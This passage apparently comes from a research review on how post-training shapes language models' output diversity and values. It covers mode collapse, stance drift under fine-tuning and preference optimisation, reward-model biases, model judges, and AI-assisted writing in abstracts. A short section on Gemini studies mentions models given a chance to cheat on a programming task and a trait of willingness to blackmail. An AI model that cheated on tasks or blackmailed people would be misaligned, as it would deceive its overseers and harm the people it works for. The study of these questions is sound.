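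Typicality bias therefore plausibly contributed to the drop from 0.46 to 0.24, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because training under a weak KL penalty also exaggerates well-founded preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest recovering variety by asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities, which increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for many answers without probabilities.

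### Narrow examples have the same effect

Imitation can reduce variety just as severely when the examples are too much alike. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by fine-tuning a model on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. The fewer topics the examples covered, the fewer the model used in its own stories. Training on more examples also made models' stories less varied. Larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before fine-tuning but less varied ones afterwards, perhaps because they fitted the examples more closely.

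Their remedy separates what a text is about from how well it is written. During pre-training, they put short tags before each passage, such as its topic, setting and characters. During fine-tuning, the model saw the tags for each example answer but was not trained to predict them. It therefore learned to write a good answer for given tags, while its choice of tags stayed close to what it had learned in pre-training. When generating text, it produced the tags first. For the largest model (2.5 billion parameters), ordinary fine-tuning lowered the measure of variety from 8.56 to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

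Springer and colleagues did not try this method on summaries. Tags for a summary might record which points it covers or whether it keeps the author's voice. But the method preserves the range of choices in the pre-training text, including bad ones. A story can be set almost anywhere, but a summary of the beach post should probably always mention the date.

A second study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), measured variety after each stage of training in the Olmo 3 family of models, on 15 tasks that included summarizing Reddit posts and news. One version, first trained to imitate answers from two other models, lost 62% of its original variety from imitation and only 4% more from DPO. Another version, which imitated answers from a wider range of sources, lost 38% from imitation and a further 23% from DPO. Both ended up with a little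 over a third of their original variety. The comparison is imperfect because the second version started from the first one's imitation stage, but it suggests that DPO removes more variety when imitation has left more.

Thousands of people wrote the TL;DRs, which helps explain why Llama's summaries stayed so varied after it was trained to imitate them. Summaries from a single outlet or model would provide less variety, even if each was better written. A small set of examples can be enough to make a model repeat itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that other researchers traced one open model's repeated stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. In the paper's own test of 20 models, banning the overused names mostly led the models to overuse different ones.

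### When lost variety is a loss of values

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much a model's repeated summaries of one text contradicted each other, on a scale where scores above 1 mean more contradiction than agreement. Models that had imitated news bullet points, with or without TL;DRs, scored between 1.05 and 1.10, while training on the synthetic pairs lowered the score to 0.88. If two summaries of the same post disagree about whether the young man has been on a date before, at least one of them is wrong, so this kind of variety doesn't help the reader.

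In their second study, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the variety that disappeared along with wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones. The share of the loss that was among correct answers was less than 10% on one programming test but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Consistent answers can also be wrong. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers did worse than taking a single answer, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

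The loss concerns values when the missing summaries were defensible choices, as in the wedding-dress comparison that split the labelers four to three. That split produces a reward gap of 0.29. If the starting model is equally likely to write either summary, the best policy at β = 0.05 writes the winner about 315 times as often as the other, so readers would almost never see the kind of summary that three of the seven labelers preferred.

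Variety across summaries of different texts matters more here than variety across repeated summaries of one text. A person who reads a single summary of a post loses little if the model would write the same one again. But when summaries of a travel piece, a football column and a guide to food trends all begin the same way, the model has replaced several norms with one. A trainer who chose TL;DRs because they came from a range of communities would lose much of that range.

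The second study by Karouzos and colleagues suggests that the risk is greater on contested subjects. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes questions about values, the version of Olmo 3 that had learned from two models lost 78% of its variety. The researchers regard the loss in summarization as a tradeoff for large gains in quality, but fear that a similar loss on contested questions could impose a single perspective. Summaries of political arguments or of quarrels between couples may belong with the contested subjects, although researchers classify them as summarization.

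Their measures show how much a model's outputs differ but not which views have disappeared, so they can't settle this. A program could sort right answers from wrong ones in the programming test, but people would have to read the summaries that training made rare and decide which were mistakes and which were reasonable ways to summarize the post.

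## Which training data in fact sets a model's values

The choice between existing summaries and solicited comparisons affects a model's values only if training on them changes those values. By the time a model learns to summarize, it has already learned from a huge amount of other text, and its developer has often trained it to chat as well. Researchers have started to trace when values appear during training, but in chat models answering questions, not in summarizers.

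Most earlier studies tested finished models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), for example, compared models' answers with public opinion polls. Testing only the finished model can show whose opinions its answers resemble, but not which stage of training they came from.

### Stances learned from examples

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested chat models repeatedly during training. They used 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. They treated the average probabilities for a topic as the model's value on it. This is a narrow sense of "value" because it includes an answer's position but not the reasons for it. Two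 of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

The first measure, *drift magnitude*, is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. If a model's answers about immigration went from 40% neutral to 78% neutral, the magnitude would be 0.38. The second, *drift time*, is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability nears its highest or lowest point.

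The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two public sets of example answers. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written ones. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, the same model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

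These changes match the stances in the training data. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. The people who built these datasets only wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in an example answer, including its stance.

Google's chat models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that were only pre-trained and then fine-tuned on Gemini's usual example answers. The released versions had also been through reinforcement learning and other training. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that gave them a chance to cheat. The researchers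 had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

Deleting bad examples from the training data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to fix a model's values, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which examined traits such as negative emotion and a willingness to blackmail. Adding good examples seems more promising. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the traits they wanted and then on artificial chats that demonstrated them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data. Both results come from chat models, but the first suggests that filtering out the TL;DRs that show a norm most clearly may not keep a model from learning that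 norm from the rest.

Bhatia and colleagues' experiment shows that example answers strongly affect a model's stances, but it doesn't show that people's unprompted writing does, because models wrote most of the answers that set those stances. It is therefore weaker evidence for found summaries than it first seems, even though a model also learns from those by imitation. The researchers looked at 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals, a habit they trace to GPT-3.5. OpenAI presumably trained that habit with human feedback, so a model that imitates GPT-3.5 may pick up values that OpenAI's labelers taught GPT-3.5.

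### Why the comparisons changed so little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned chat models on two popular collections of comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which contains AI ratings of chat answers. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO needs no starting model for reference and largely stops adjusting a pair once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. They report that stances changed little. With UltraFeedback, for instance, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13 under any method.

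Preference optimization sometimes had more than a little effect. On climate action, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 by which supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca raised support for immigration. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was also 40 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for PPO and SimPO. These larger adjustments may explain some of the apparent dominance of examples.

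The researchers' main explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance. They call the difference in stance between the two answers the *value gap*. To see why a small gap matters, suppose a reward model scores an answer by its stance *s* and its tone *t*, so that r = as + bt. Training depends only on the difference between the two scores:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = a(s₁ − s₂) + b(t₁ − t₂)

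If both answers take the same stance, the first term is zero whatever *a* is. The comparison may teach the model a lot about tone, but it can't show how much the labeler cares about the stance. Imitation doesn't have this limitation, because it doesn't subtract one answer from another.

Suppose a woman writes on Reddit that her boyfriend lied to her, and two model-written summaries both state as a fact that he lied. A labeler can prefer the clearer one, but that choice can't teach the model to write "she says he lied", because neither summary is worded that way. If the model learned from TL;DRs to leave out the attribution, comparisons between its own summaries will not correct that. Comparisons can teach coverage, because two summaries of a post often cover different amounts of it. This may be why coverage improved most when Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons.

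### Comparisons between opposing answers

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues again compared chat answers, but this time the answers in each pair differed widely in the values they expressed. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer always won in one version of the data and always lost in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the winning stance changed for the smallest Llama model after it had been trained on WildChat.

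| Topic | Winning answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Supporting | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposing | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Supporting | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposing | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Supporting | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Opposing | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, a model that had mostly avoided taking sides on abortion came to support or oppose it, depending only on which answers the comparisons favored. The same method had barely moved its stance with ordinary comparisons. This is good evidence for the value-gap explanation, and it shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't set a model's values permanently. The starting point still matters. When the comparisons favored answers opposing climate action, a Qwen model's support fell by 0.37 but its opposition rose by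 only 0.08, because most of the lost support turned into neutrality.

The near-zero results for PPO are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did produce larger changes. But their main runs used a β of 0.05, the same as Stiennon and colleagues', and with that value the best policy should follow the reward model closely. A reward difference of 0.5 would multiply the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. If the reward model had learned which side was supposed to win, PPO must have stopped far short of the best policy. One likely reason is that its learning rate was a twentieth of DPO's. PPO can change stances, since in another of their runs it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 and opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54.

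A trainer who wants comparisons to teach a particular norm should collect pairs that differ in whether they follow it. In the case of the lying boyfriend, someone could add "she says" to one copy of a summary and ask labelers to choose between the two. Thousands of ordinary comparisons might contain very few such pairs.

### What a reward model inherits

*Value Drifts* starts from pre-trained models and doesn't separate out the values that come from pre-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined those values in reward models for chat in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model starts as a language model, and training it on comparisons may not remove everything the language model had learned.

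The researchers used ten leading public reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the models were built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about *agency*, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, meaning relationships (love, family, friendship). Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the questions were about the worst thing instead.

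These differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were that many standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed bell curves of equal width, a random one from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The labels "agency" and "communion" describe only how the two families compare with each other. Both families favored communion among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models had on average 3.67 words about communion and 2.33 about agency, while the Gemma-based models had five about communion and none about agency.

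These ten models had also learned from different comparisons, which could have caused some of the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed it further, and the researchers estimate that it took about 100,000 or more to mitigate it.

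Training on more comparisons didn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 comparisons. Two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, also showed a striking gap. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language models' abilities, and it may have preserved their leanings too.

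The difference seems to begin in pre-training, because the same split appeared in the probabilities the Gemma and Llama models gave these words before any instruction training. The evidence is limited to a few model families, two kinds of words and mostly one-word answers. Nobody knows whether a preference for "freedom" over "love" affects how a model summarizes a quarrel. But Ladhak and colleagues found related evidence in summaries. The nationalities BART invented for people in the news followed associations it had learned in pre-training, whichever news summaries it was trained on afterwards.

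A base model can influence the final policy twice, because the policy and the reward model both start from a base model. With a weak KL penalty, even a slight bias in the reward model can become a consistent behavior in the policy, which may have started with the same bias. A stronger penalty wouldn't remove that shared bias, because it would keep the policy closer to its starting model.

In their 2020 summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a network that had already learned to imitate TL;DRs, then trained it on 64,832 comparisons. If Christian and colleagues' results carry over, some of what that model rewarded may have come from pre-training or from the Reddit users who wrote the TL;DRs, even though its scores were supposed to represent labelers' preferences. The 2020 study used different models and a different kind of text from Christian and colleagues'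 work, so 100,000 comparisons is not a threshold it needed to reach. Comparing how reward models built on different base models score the same summaries would show how much influence the earlier training kept.

### Values or surface features

Comparisons with a large value gap can still teach the wrong lesson. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if the wait is longer. These doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that had learned what the patient values would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had learned only the surface pattern would recommend more family doctors.

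They turned this into a test of nine chat models. Each prompt listed a user's past choices between two AI tools, in which a value always appeared with the same surface feature. For example, the preferred tool might always avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected one was fair and informal. The model then had to predict the user's choice between an informal tool that avoids harm and a formal one that is fair. On average, models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. All nine scored below chance, and the larger models did slightly worse.

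The rate was about the same whether the prompt contained five example choices or 40. Instructing models to follow the underlying value raised it only from 30% to 33%. Models did much better in a separate test that told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value rather than applying it.

A model that follows the surface feature is still consistent with the user's choices, because the examples never separate that feature from the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case for this reason. When they checked the test on people, they told participants which value the user held, so we don't know how well people would infer it from the choices alone. The study also put the examples in the models' prompts rather than training on them, and newer models have since replaced all nine.

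The result is still a reason to worry about summaries. Labelers who care about honest uncertainty might keep choosing summaries with phrases like "the study suggests", and these tend to be longer and more formal. A model could learn to write long, formal summaries instead of learning to be honest about uncertainty. Imitation carries the same risk, because careful scientific abstracts are formal too.

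### AI editing in scientific abstracts

We can no longer safely assume that new data from either source is human, though the debate over the two takes this for granted. For *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 words that language models favor, such as "delves" and "potential". Their evidence is the sudden rise in such words after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

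Their method estimates the share *u* of papers written with AI help. Let *p* be the share of papers that would contain a given word if people wrote without AI, projected from the trend between 2018 and 2022. Let *m* be the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers containing the word is then

q = (1 − u)p + um

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1. Replacing it with 1 and solving for *u* gives a minimum:

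u ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, but the earlier trend predicted 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts must have had AI help. To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted abstract will contain at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share.

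By this estimate, AI helped with 9% of abstracts in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, reaching 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the December figure was 89%. Over the whole of 2025, 28% of full papers with first authors based in the United Kingdom showed signs of AI help, compared with 85% for South Korea. Many of the authors presumably wanted help with their English.

*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 15.3% of engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. The 2025 share ranged from 12.9% in geotechnical journals to 34.6% in construction journals. Engineers may use AI less than biomedical researchers do, but the methods also differ. The engineering estimates seem to be based directly on the rise in word frequencies, and Holzwarth and colleagues argue that such estimates are systematically too low.

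All of these figures depend on the assumption that people's own vocabulary would have continued to follow its earlier trend. But people may have started to copy the style of language models in their own writing, or to avoid words known as signs of AI. The figures also don't show how much of each abstract the AI changed. An author who had a model correct a few articles and prepositions counts the same as one who had it write the whole abstract.

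Correcting a few grammatical errors in an abstract would hardly affect its norms, but rewriting its conclusions could, given how often models broadened medical findings in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. In passages of equal length, 68% of discussion sections and 67% of abstracts showed signs of AI help in December 2025, compared with 32% of methods sections. Thelwall found that biomedical and other authors were often most cautious in the discussion, so AI may now be editing the part of the paper where caution matters most. Researchers could test whether AI removes that caution by comparing authors' drafts with the edited versions.

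Völske and colleagues' TL;DRs date from 2006 to 2016, and the main news and science collections also appeared before ChatGPT. A trainer who wants human writing can still use these older datasets, but they contain no examples of how people summarize anything more recent. New abstracts can't reliably fill that gap, because scientists now often write them together with a model.

### AI help for paid workers

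Paid workers use AI as well. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Others may have used them without admitting it. Researchers can disable copying and pasting, show the instructions as an image or ask people not to use AI. According to Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, such measures reduce AI use but don't eliminate it.

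The survey covered written answers, so it is most relevant to commissioned summaries. A chatbot can save a lot of time for someone who has to write 50 words about a long article, but less for someone who only has to click on the better of two summaries. Still, a labeler who doesn't want to read a long source could also ask a model which summary is better, and nobody would notice from the click.

The best test of the value of comparisons would be to spend the same money on commissioned summaries, but this test is harder to run when writers may secretly use a model. If a third of them did, their summaries would partly reflect that model's norms. Even a ban on AI, like the one in Liu and colleagues' 2026 evaluation, depends on the writers' honesty.

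### Model judges and human summaries

Many trainers no longer ask people for comparisons, because a model judge is faster and cheaper. UltraFeedback shows how widely trainers now use AI ratings. Some synthetic datasets, like the one Karouzos and colleagues built for news, label every human reference as the loser in advance. If model judges also tend to prefer model-written text when the result isn't fixed in advance, training on comparisons will teach new models the habits of older ones.

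Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested this on summaries. Nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters chose between human and model-written summaries of 562 texts from the CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum datasets. To control for length, the researchers used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models to write about 100 words. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

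The judges rarely chose the human summary. Almost every judge chose the model-written summary more often when the two shared less wording. When the summaries were very similar, judges mostly contradicted themselves by always picking whichever came first or whichever came last. The judges also preferred summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, so they weren't simply recognizing a much stronger writer.

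But the study had no human judges for comparison, so it can't show that the models were wrong. People have also often preferred model-written summaries to CNN/DailyMail's bullet points. In contrast, the much larger model judges in Liu and colleagues' 2026 evaluation usually favored careful human summaries. A model judge's preference for model-written text may therefore depend on how good the human summary is, how capable the judge is, or both.

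A related worry is that a judge favors its own writing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies greatly exaggerated this bias. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability the judge gave to its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge was equally likely to vote for the replacement, it had misjudged quality rather than favored its own writing.

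After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across nine datasets, and none remained for summaries. On CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 gave other models' inferior summaries an average probability about 18 points higher than the 49.2% it gave its own, so the 49.2% reflects a seemingly strong bias that disappears in the comparison. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, and so did both models on XSum. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, so the result depends partly on its judgments.

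This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, because the control replaced one model's text with another's. A judge could treat all models' summaries alike and still prefer them to human ones.

It is also unclear which stage of training produces such a preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested short stories instead of summaries, following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through imitation training and DPO. The stories the models wrote became more predictable to an unrelated model, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the models judged which story was better, they hardly shifted toward preferring predictable ones. Training did make their judgments more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

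The wording of the question made a larger difference. When the researchers asked which of two texts was "more creative" instead of "better", one of the trained judges chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A trainer who uses a model judge therefore has to check each question separately. For summaries, a basic check would be to have people and the judge compare the same pairs, some of which include a summary written by a careful person, and see whether the judge rejects that summary when people don't.
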